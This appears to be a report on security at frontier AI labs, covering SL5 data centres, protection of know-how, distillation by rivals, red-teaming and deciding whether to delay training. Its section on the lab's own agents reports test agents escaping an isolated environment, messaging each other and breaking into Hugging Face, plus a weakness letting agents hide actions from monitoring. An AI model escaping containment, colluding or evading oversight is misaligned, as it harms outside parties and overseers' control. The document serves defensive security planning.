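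When a lab buys new equipment for links between sites, the purchase contract should require "post-quantum" encryption, which should resist future quantum computers. The devices may stay in use well into the 2030s, and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA wants agencies to move to this encryption because adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to read later. This risk is less serious for model weights than for diplomatic secrets, since a model that a thief can read only after ten years will be worth very little. Three federal bodies also said that recent advances in AI pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. So a lab has no reason to delay a link over this risk.

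A lab that waits until its secure hall opens to start vetting staff could have an empty hall for months. Keeping two people in the hall around the clock takes 336 hours of staff time a week. At 35 hours each, that is about ten people with the highest sensitivity level, without allowing for holidays or time spent escorting repair crews. The draft also requires the lab to screen these people again every 13 months.

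### Preparing without paying the full cost

Few labs would accept SL5 today, and most of their current models may not justify it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author on RAND's 2024 report, recommends developing everything needed to raise security quickly, even if nobody deploys all of it at once. Everyday research would carry on as before until someone decides that a model needs the extra protection.

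Suppose a lab is about to build a data centre with ten halls and doesn't know whether it will ever need SL5. It has three possible layouts:

- **Ten ordinary halls.** If the need arises, the lab converts one of them.
- **Nine ordinary halls and one prepared hall.** The prepared hall has complete walls with few openings, its own power and cooling, room for interlocking doors and shielded racks, and empty conduits for protected cables. The lab adds the racks, guards and restrictions only when it needs them.
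- **Nine ordinary halls and one fully secure hall.** Everything is in place on opening day.

All the figures below are invented. The last two columns show the expected cost, which is the extra cost now plus the later cost multiplied by the chance of needing SL5.

| Layout | Extra cost now | Later cost, if needed | Wait after deciding | Expected cost at a 10% chance | Expected cost at a 50% chance |
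|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | $300 million | 24 months | $30 million | $150 million |
| Prepared | $30 million | $120 million | 6 months | $42 million | $90 million |
| Fully secure | $150 million | None | None | $150 million | $150 million |

If the chance of needing SL5 is *p*, the prepared layout has a lower expected cost than the ordinary one when 30 + 120*p* is less than 300*p*, which is true when *p* is above about 17%. The fully secure hall costs more than the prepared one unless the lab is certain to need SL5, in which case the table gives them the same cost. But the table leaves out the guards and the slower work that the fully secure hall brings from the first day, so its true cost is higher.

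The delay may be a bigger problem than the cost. If Chinese developers are seven to eight months behind, as Rosen and Covino estimate, a 24-month conversion would finish long after a stolen model had lost most of its value. Even a six-month wait would use up most of that lead. A lab with a prepared hall should therefore decide in advance which test results will make it switch the protection on, and run those tests early in training.

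Preparation also needs upkeep. Vetted employees leave, software starts to depend on the internet again, and staff forget how to move a job into the hall. Running one real project there for a few weeks every year, under the full rules, would reveal such problems. It would also test the six-month target, which is still only a goal. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says that Thiergart's organisation is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs, which may produce better evidence.

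### Would labs accept isolation, and would it hold?

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. Labs were still far from that level of protection a year later. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, while some were much further behind. The SL5 Task Force acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research.

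In her talk, Thiergart also lists reasons why a lab can't simply copy how governments protect secrets. American security clearances take too long for the industry. Many of the labs' technical staff aren't American citizens, and the labs can't replace them. Dividing information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would reduce productivity too much. Leading engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. She also asked whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all.

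The 2026 draft answers several of these objections. Engineers could work from a secure office in San Francisco, over encrypted links to the distant data centre. A private vetting scheme with five levels would replace clearances. Losing the public service would also matter less to the kind of lab the draft describes, whose models are valuable mainly for the research they do inside the company.

Training across several sites is harder to do this way, because enclaves can't be connected directly by network. Thiergart and colleagues accept that it may be infeasible. Their one speculative alternative is for couriers to carry disks between the sites once a day, so that the lab can combine what each copy of the model has learned. A lab whose plans depend on linking several data centres would probably refuse these restrictions unless a government required them.

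A lab could isolate only its most capable internal model, keeping it in a single prepared hall, without changing how it does the rest of its research. This would be much less demanding than isolating the whole company. Anthropic's plan to run some models in isolated environments suggests that labs may accept this limited isolation.

Whether isolation would keep a leading state out is less certain. Some of RAND's experts doubted that anything would, and its list of attack routes includes digital access to networks with no outside connection. Three weaknesses stand out in the 2026 draft, all of which its authors acknowledge:

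- A lab still has to bring in training data from outside, and the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker from hiding something harmful in it.
- Private vetting may not be good enough to find a state's agents.
- The lab's own security chief would certify the site, which may give outsiders little real assurance.

The hardware limit on outgoing data best answers these doubts, because it would still slow a theft from inside the enclave. It wouldn't stop sabotage, since an attacker can ruin a model without taking anything out. Isolation therefore protects better against theft of the weights than against sabotage of the model.

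A lab can start before settling this argument, because a prepared hall, an enclave with a hardware limit and a vetted team would also help against the more common OC4 operations. Measures worth having only against an OC5 attacker, such as the 100-decibel racks, can wait longer if the building has room for them.

### Proposals for a national effort

Nevo thinks a sufficiently secure data centre is unlikely without support from the American government. He expects companies to spend too little on security by themselves, because a company bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily falls behind competitors that don't.

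His alternative is a national sprint of two to three years, which White House officials would coordinate across defence, energy, commerce and intelligence agencies. For buildings, it would have three stages:

1. **A feasibility study** would check whether the government could convert an existing site, and which legal powers it would need.
2. **Small pilot sites** would run finished models but not train new ones. They could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it needed SL5.
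3. **Full-scale sites** would belong to the government and operate as public-private partnerships, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. They would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The government would also share tamper-protection methods it has so far kept to itself and speed up clearances for key staff. New vetting rules for AI workers might require changes to employment law, and Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for such changes.

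RAND's more hopeful view of what builders can do today is compatible with Nevo's, because RAND's covers only sites for running finished models, while Nevo describes sites that could make full use of a frontier model. Together, the two proposals make the pilot sites the most convincing part of the sprint. A pilot needs less money and less new technology than a full-scale site, and it could plausibly open before 2029. But it can't protect a model during training, so the developer's own site would still need strong defences.

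Thiergart's talk suggests cheaper ways for the government to help, such as offering less expensive power or exemptions from some building rules to labs that reach SL4 or SL5. These incentives might persuade a lab to build the prepared hall, but they wouldn't give it access to intelligence files.

### What government has offered so far

By late 2026, the most visible form of help was guidance. In July, NIST released *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), and took public comments until 25 September. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations, in response to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST also held a workshop in July, with talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework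 from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026). A lab designing a building now can't wait for the final official standard, but it can use these drafts to avoid choices that would obviously conflict with it.

The NSA's best-known contribution is its key role in a voluntary programme for testing AI models, reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Such tests can show how dangerous a model would be if stolen, and so how much protection it needs, but they don't prevent theft.

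Some help may be secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". Outsiders can't tell whether these measures include protection against theft. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

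Thiergart and colleagues note that government contractors can already get encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than the one in their draft, and may be able to use a programme of trusted chip factories. A lab with a government contract should ask whether its own sites qualify.

Every lab can make its requests specific enough for an agency to answer. It might ask the agency to check the 20 or so people who can copy the weights against intelligence files, review its building plans confidentially before construction, and give its most capable model a place in any pilot site. The review is the most urgent, because the advice is much less useful once the builders have poured the concrete.

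## Other claims on the security team: know-how, model outputs and AI agents

Almost all the work described so far protects the weights. The same engineers could instead guard the lab's know-how, stop competitors from training on its models' outputs, or control its own AI agents. Any of these could reasonably come first. Know-how may be worth more than any one model, competitors are probably distilling models every day, and one lab's agents have already broken into another company.

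### Secrets that fit into a conversation

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better. They list 44 attack routes and say 38 come from RAND's 2024 report. Five of the six new ones concern people: former employees, questions that draw out secrets in conversation, a glance at someone's screen, surveillance from inside the organisation, and surveillance from outside it. The sixth is tampered training data that leads a model to collect or leak secrets.

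Limits on outbound data are useless against most of these routes because an insight can be so small, and a conversation in a café doesn't use the lab's network. One example in the study is an idea that somebody could explain in a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, that is 4,500 words, or about 27 KB of text. Under a cap of 100 kbit/s, a 2 TB model would take five years to send, but this text would take about two seconds.

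Some insights are much larger, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Knowing what doesn't work is valuable too, since a rival who learns it can skip the failed experiments.

The main defence for know-how is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the part they need. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new training method combines five ideas, all 500 researchers know all five, and each researcher has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking what they know. The chance that the whole method leaks in a given year is then about 39%. If only ten people know all five ideas and everyone else knows one, the chance that one of those ten leaks the whole method is about 1%. Leaks would be just as frequent, but a rival would usually get only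 a fifth of the method.

The study sets five security levels for insights, matched to the same five kinds of attacker as before:

| Level | How the lab divides its know-how | Some of the other new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No formal division | Software that detects intruders on important devices |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it | Secure messaging, exit procedures, staff training |
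| 3 | Named compartments, each with its own members and confidentiality agreement | No personal devices or removable disks, limits on screenshots |
| 4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | Soundproof rooms, travel rules, no AI coding assistants that run outside the lab |
| 5 | Nobody works in two of the top compartments | No remote work, government-style vetting, housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 impose little burden, and many labs may already have most of their measures in place. The restrictions become noticeable at level 3, and at levels 4 and 5 they would probably change how the whole company works. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, and strict compartments prevent this. The experts largely agreed that strong measures are needed and that they are a heavy burden, but disagreed about whether a particular lab's insights justify it.

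Internal AI tools can also leak information between compartments. A coding assistant that searches all of the lab's code may show employees material from compartments they can't open, so it should have no more access than the person using it.

The study is a good guide to what to consider but weak evidence of how likely each route is. It drew on 20 experts, only one of whom it lists as an AI researcher, and they met in May 2025, more than a year before publication. Their greatest concern was human intelligence, meaning spying through people, and the cases of Ding at Google and the hidden recorder at OpenAI suggest this concern was justified.

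### When know-how is worth more than a model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, as an example of know-how that outlasts any single model. A rival that stole this method before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

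Stolen methods are especially useful to a rival that is short of chips. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole eight months of unpublished progress could train an equally good model with half the chips. This would matter a great deal to Chinese developers. Lawfare, a legal and security commentary site, points to evidence that export restrictions on chips are holding back their models. DeepSeek, for example, delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

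A state with capable engineers and enough chips to train large models would therefore likely gain more from insights than from one model's weights, provided the insights work on its systems and nobody is about to publish or rediscover them. China's leading developers clearly have the engineers. Weights are worth more to a criminal gang, a state that can't train a frontier model, or any state that wants a model's hacking abilities right away.

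Even a lab that values its know-how more than its weights should usually secure the weights first or at the same time, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The study allows different targets for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how, which would be sensible for a lab with little time.

To reach level 2, the lab can start by listing its 20 most valuable unpublished techniques and the people who know each one. It can then restrict access to the documents that describe them, agree on what staff may say at conferences, and remind departing staff what they can't share. Much of this work belongs to research managers, so it needn't take engineers away from protecting the weights.

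### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, which any customer can buy without breaking in. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

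The agencies claim that since at least late 2024, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. They say the companies spread their requests over many accounts and bought access through resellers that hid their location. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' AI development, and think the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They say, for example, that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

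China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

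The charge of double standards has some support. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data. But the cases differ if the Chinese companies broke the American labs' terms of use, as the agencies allege. The ministry denied the accusation but also defended distillation as normal, so its reply doesn't settle what the six companies did.

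The agencies' account has weaknesses too. It lists the models and skills that each company supposedly copied, but not the records behind the claims. It includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. Later updates to DeepSeek's models may explain this. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations earlier in the year, but both companies have a commercial interest in the matter.

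Some distillation is very likely, because it costs little and is hard to prevent. A lab can also check its own records for signs of it.

### What distillation gives an attacker that theft does not

| | Distillation | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Examples for training a model of their own | The finished model |
| Access needed | Ordinary customer accounts | A break-in or an insider |
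| Quality | Usually weaker than the original | Identical to the original |
| Unreleased models | Out of reach | Within reach |
| Further work | Training, with the chips and engineers it requires | Only enough computing power to run the model |
| Choice of skills | The attacker can combine the best of several labs' models | The attacker gets one lab's model as it is |
| What the lab can still do | Block accounts and change future answers | Almost nothing |

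Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in an April 2026 memo that distilled copies don't match the full abilities of American models but sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also warned that distillation lets foreign developers leave out the originals' safeguards. A thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards too.

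Theft does more damage at once than distillation, especially when the model is unreleased, but an attacker can repeat distillation with each new release and the damage builds gradually. A rival that distils well may have less reason to risk a break-in. An attacker can also combine the two methods by using a stolen model to generate unlimited training data without being monitored.

A limit on outbound data can't help against distillation. Ten billion tokens may be enough for a large campaign, and a service that produces a million tokens a second sends out that many in less than three hours.

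The agencies recommend three immediate actions, which are to detect suspicious use, change the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information with other AI and cloud companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists several warning signs:

- An account runs around the clock without normal breaks.
- A new subscription reaches its maximum usage almost immediately.
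- One person's subscription handles as much traffic as a large company.
- Many accounts behave in a coordinated way.

The agencies suggest that labs respond to suspected distillers by limiting how much reasoning the model shows, varying its style, or quietly sending the requests to a weaker model. A lab should be cautious with hidden changes, because most suspects may be innocent. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers, and an alert flags 90% of the distillers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 distillers and about 10,000 ordinary customers. Some of those customers may rely on the model for medical or engineering work, so the lab should ask for proof of identity before it lowers the quality of their answers. The agencies also want labs to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, since hidden changes could spoil their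 tests.

Another option is differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to the answers. It makes extraction harder but can make the model less accurate for everyone.

Anthropic bans accounts, blocks the addresses of certain organisations and has its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full. But Tom's Hardware points out that developers can buy records of legitimate users' conversations from other services. Checks on Anthropic's own customers wouldn't catch that. The defences will therefore probably make distillation more expensive rather than stop it.

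Most of this work suits the staff who already deal with fraud and misuse. It also helps a little to protect the weights, because an intruder who hides pieces of them in the model's ordinary answers needs many accounts to receive them all. Records of prompts and answers can also serve both purposes.

### When the intruder is the lab's own software

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It needs credentials and may take many steps before anybody looks at its work. This went badly wrong with agents at OpenAI in July 2026.

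OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the tests in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible (about 200, according to a security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*). The agents got out of the test environment and searched for the answers elsewhere.

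An outside investigation by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's technical report shows how many chances the company had to stop them:

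| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a shared internal service, and an OpenAI team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to the tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that intruders had administrator control of the service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resumed |
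| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents, and it began to contain them |

More than three weeks passed between the alert on 27 June and the containment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

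Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation team had three people and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. The basic facts don't depend on that model alone, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both found traces of the same activity.

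OpenAI shares this problem with Anthropic and Meta, which have both said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Defences that work against agents and thieves

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and access to credentials for the service that stores its secrets. A foreign intruder looking for the weights would want this level of access. Much of OpenAI's response would also make theft harder. In early July it had stopped giving new research jobs a shared credential. After 19 July it blocked outgoing connections, moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage and removed the copies from their old locations. It also stopped training the main model behind the attack.

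| Ordinary measure | Effect on an agent | Effect on a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can reach only what its task requires | A stolen account opens fewer systems |
| No internet access by default | It can't attack other companies | It is harder to send data out |
| Separate, short-lived credentials for each task | Agents can't all act under one identity | A stolen key soon expires, and the logs show where it came from |
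| A separate isolated machine for each task | An escape affects one machine | The intruder has to break in again to go further |
| Authority to stop a job at the first serious alert | The activity ends while it is still small | The theft ends before much data has left |

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that the whole escalation went through one piece of shared infrastructure that had more access than it needed. A lab should therefore start with the internal services that many agents can use. Each agent should also have its own identity, because an agent that uses a researcher's account has all of the researcher's permissions.

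The agents got around OpenAI's network controls by exploiting previously unknown flaws, so no single barrier is enough. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. It also wants organisations to test their defences continuously with AI agents, because a harmless-looking change can open a gap.

Some work on agents does little to stop thieves. Training models to behave better, or having software check an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would not reveal a bribed employee. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is encouraging for everyday use, though the company ran the test itself. When a lab switches safeguards off to measure a model's full abilities, it loses this protection,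 so those tests need the strongest isolation.

The other difference is that agents act faster than people. A person approving requests can't keep up with hundreds of agents that share what they discover, so the system should automatically refuse anything outside an agent's permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends monitoring sequences of actions, because each step may look harmless by itself.

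### Which of the four should come first

| What is at risk | Damage | Likelihood | Overlap with defences for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Severe and irreversible, worst for unreleased models | Uncertain, with no confirmed public theft by December 2025 | Complete |
| Know-how | Possibly greater in the long run, if the rival has chips and engineers | High, and often impossible to detect | Moderate: insider programme, sign-in and device security |
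| Model outputs | Gradual, as rivals catch up sooner and more cheaply | Very high for any popular model | Small: account checks and records of answers |
| The lab's own agents | From outages to break-ins elsewhere, and possibly theft of the weights | High, with incidents at three labs | Large: permissions, network limits and credentials |

Protecting the weights should come first at most labs, even though weight theft is the least likely of these threats, because a theft is so damaging and permanent and the lab can do a lot about it. Distillation is far more common, but nobody knows how to stop it while selling access to the model.

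However, the overlap should change the order of the work. As an invented example, suppose a lab counts a stolen model as a loss of 100 and a serious break-in by its own agents as a loss of 30. Better monitoring of the weight storage would cut the yearly chance of theft by four percentage points. Blocking internet access from research machines would cut it by only two, but would also cut the yearly chance of an agent break-in by ten. Monitoring is twice as effective against theft, but across both threats it reduces the expected yearly loss by 4 (4% of 100), while blocking internet access reduces it by 5 (2% of 100 plus 10% of 30). A lab that scores each measure only against theft will rank some of its most valuable measures too low.

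A lab with little time can therefore begin with controls on permissions, network access and credentials, which both protect the weights and contain the agents. Meanwhile, research managers can bring the protection of know-how up to level 2, and the fraud team can deal with distillation. If a lab plans to publish its model's weights soon, secrecy will protect that model only until release, so its engineers have more reason to work first on protecting unpublished methods and controlling agents.

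## Testing the defences and deciding whether to wait

Security measures can look finished and still fail, as OpenAI's test environment did before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 post that some of its tests had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A lab finds such weaknesses by having people attack its systems, and the results help it decide whether it is ready for its next model.

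### Hiring people to break in

Outside attackers are useful because the people who built a system tend to overlook the same things. Two small security firms showed this in 2026. The Indian Express reports that in July, three researchers at Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reached internal systems, including the repository that holds most of the company's code. In late October, another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. OpenAI says its repository doesn't contain model weights, and Anthropic says the data Cathedral accessed included business contacts and basic account records. Still, Hacktron's three researchers, using a commercial AI model, were a much smaller team than the ten professionals RAND describes as an OC3 attacker.

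A few days after the Anthropic break-in became public, OpenAI announced that Cathedral's researchers would attack its defences alongside its own teams. It also more than quadrupled its rewards for outsiders who report critical flaws, to as much as $172,000 with bonuses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). The maximum reward is less than 2% of the $10 million that RAND assumes for one OC4 operation. Rewards mostly bring in reports of individual flaws, so a lab also needs a red team that tries to get all the way to the weights.

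No lab can afford a red team as large as a state's. Six testers working for six weeks provide 36 person-weeks, while an OC4 operation with 100 people working for a year has 5,200. The lab can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start, such as an employee's laptop, the source code, a network map or help from one staff member. Each of these replaces months of work that a state could do for itself. The people who watch for intrusions shouldn't know the date of the test, but a manager who does should be able to stop it at any time.

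The contract should also pay for a second visit to check the fixes. METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the patches.

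AI agents can test more often than people. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking one of the company's public models to check his very simple personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, though he thinks many were harmless by themselves. OpenAI now uses its models to look for weaknesses in its own systems continuously. In September, teams of its agents found previously unknown flaws while trying to break out of restricted environments. One was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising that it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so even a company that installed every update immediately would have remained exposed.

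### Trying to steal a dummy model

A lab can test its outbound limits and alerts together by having authorised testers try to send a worthless file to a server it controls outside its network. The file should contain random numbers, be as large as the weights and sit in the same storage under the same access rules. Nobody should use real weights for this, because a mistake could leak them.

A full-size file shows whether a huge transfer sets off an alarm. A smaller one is a better test of the limits, since a thief would probably compress the model first. The share that gets out is the speed of the connection, multiplied by the time until somebody stops the transfer, divided by the size of the file. For the 125 GB compressed copy used earlier, the results are:

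| Cap on outgoing data | Stopped after 30 minutes | Stopped after 8 hours | Stopped after 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | All of it | All of it | All of it |
| 10 Mbit/s | 1.8% | 29% | All of it |
| 100 kbit/s | 0.02% | 0.3% | 4.3% |

If the lab took eight hours to respond, more than a quarter of the model would get out even under the 10 Mbit/s cap, and RAND warns that a quarter might be dangerous by itself. The lab could fix this by responding faster or lowering the cap, and the test shows whether the response time or the cap is further from what the plan assumed.

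The testers should make one fast attempt and one slow attempt that stays just below the cap. The slow one might need months to finish, so they can run it for a week and extrapolate. A separate test should check whether someone can carry a disk out of the data centre.

### Looking for intruders already inside

Red teams show whether someone could get in, but an intruder may already have been inside for months. A threat hunt assumes this has happened and looks for traces that the automatic alerts missed. The hunters choose a specific suspicion, such as an automated account that reads the weights at unusual hours, and check a year or more of records for it.

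A hunt for intruders that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless the lab knows how good its hunters are. To measure this, a colleague can plant harmless traces beforehand and count how many the hunters find. Suppose the lab thinks there is a 20% chance of an intruder, and its hunters usually find 60% of planted traces. If they were equally likely to find a real intruder, a clean result would lower the chance to about 9%. But an intruder working for a state hides much better than a planted trace. If the hunters would find only 20% of such intruders, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 17%.

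Decoys can catch an intruder between hunts. A decoy is a file or password that looks valuable but nobody has a reason to use, such as a folder named after an unreleased model and filled with random numbers. Opening or using one raises an alarm. The lab can set up a few in a day. They also catch curious employees and AI agents that search for credentials.

The main advantage of decoys is that they cause few false alarms once the team has excluded backups and routine scans. This matters because people stop trusting alerts that are often wrong. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. Only a very small group should have access to the list of decoys, because an intruder who obtains it can avoid them all. Decoys also won't catch an intruder who already knows where the real weights are.

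### How much a passed test proves

A failed break-in tells a lab much less than a successful one, which proves that a weakness exists. If a red team fails five times in a row, and each attempt is an independent trial with the same odds, the chance of success could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Even a much lower chance matters, because a state that keeps trying needs to succeed only once. Bringing the upper limit down to 2% would take 149 failures in a row, and no lab will pay for that many attempts.

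The calculation also assumes that the testers are as good as the attacker. States may know of vulnerabilities that nobody else does, have agents on the lab's staff, or get access to equipment before it is delivered, and a hired team can legally imitate only some of this. A passed test is therefore reasonable evidence that the defences would stop criminals, weak evidence that they would stop OC4 attackers, and almost no evidence that they would stop OC5 attackers.

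Tests also find problems only where testers thought to check. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour its models showed in the 2026 incidents. Those audits examined the models' behaviour, not the company's security, but the same limit applies to security tests. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues rated better specifications for red-teaming as highly cost-effective. Such specifications would at least show outsiders what a lab's testers tried.

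### A few numbers worth tracking

Six numbers tell a lab's leaders most of what they need to know between tests:

| Number | Direction | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stray copies found in the latest search | Towards zero | The search misses a supplier's storage |
| People and automated accounts that can read the weights without asking | Down | Others can grant themselves access |
| Time for a compressed copy to leave each system | Up | The cap exists only in a setting that an intruder can change |
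| Time from the first suspicious act to someone with authority to stop it | Down | The team practises only on easy cases |
| Time from finding a serious flaw to installing the fix everywhere | Down | The average hides a few very old flaws |
| Exemptions from the security rules | Down | Teams stop recording them |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert once monitoring has flagged suspicious behaviour. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. When a model reached the internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. That is much faster than the three weeks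 between the June alert and the containment in July. But this monitoring covers what models think and do, so a human intruder might not trigger it. It also uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of progress, because it rises both when security gets worse and when testing gets better. Brockman calls it an "anti-goal" to produce more findings for people to check. He wants a shorter path from discovering a flaw to safely installing the fix.

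### When security will not be ready in time

Sooner or later, one of these numbers will be unacceptable when a new model is due. The lab then has four options:

| Option | Effect on theft | What remains exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training | The new weights don't exist yet | Older models and know-how | Lost time |
| Keep the model internal | Closes the public service as a route and prevents distillation by customers | Insiders, stolen accounts and the lab's own agents | Lost sales |
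| Limit who may use it | Leaves fewer accounts through which data can leak | Nearly everything else | Some lost sales and frustrated customers |
| Go ahead | None | Everything | None until something goes wrong |

Limiting a release mainly protects against misuse. It does little to prevent theft, because the weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces them, whether or not the model is released. Only delaying training removes that risk, so a lab has to decide on any delay before the run begins, or at the latest while the model is still too weak to be worth stealing.

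How long a lab should wait depends on which security measures it is waiting for. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 20% now and will fall to 5% once new measures are ready in three months. If the model is worth stealing for a year, starting immediately means a total risk of about 9%, because the model is poorly protected for the first three months. Waiting lowers the risk to 5%. The wait is worthwhile if a theft would do at least 25 times as much harm as a three-month delay (1 ÷ 0.04). For a lab that values its model at $20 billion, the harm from theft might be well above or well below that threshold, depending on how much the delay costs and whether the lab counts harm to the public.

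While it waits, the lab can train smaller models, as OpenAI did in August 2026, and use them to check the new defences.

### The argument over waiting

Supporters of waiting point out that a lab can recover from a delay more easily than from the theft of its weights, which can't be undone. They can also argue that security work rarely gets finished while research continues. According to The Indian Express, some OpenAI employees who raised concerns came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left the company in April 2026, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A pause changes this because researchers can't resume until the security work is done.

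Opponents reply that a lab that waits alone lets less careful rivals overtake it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him, though its presenter favours slowing down if necessary. Brockman adds that companies have published models with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the best. One lab's pause therefore won't delay dangerous abilities for long.

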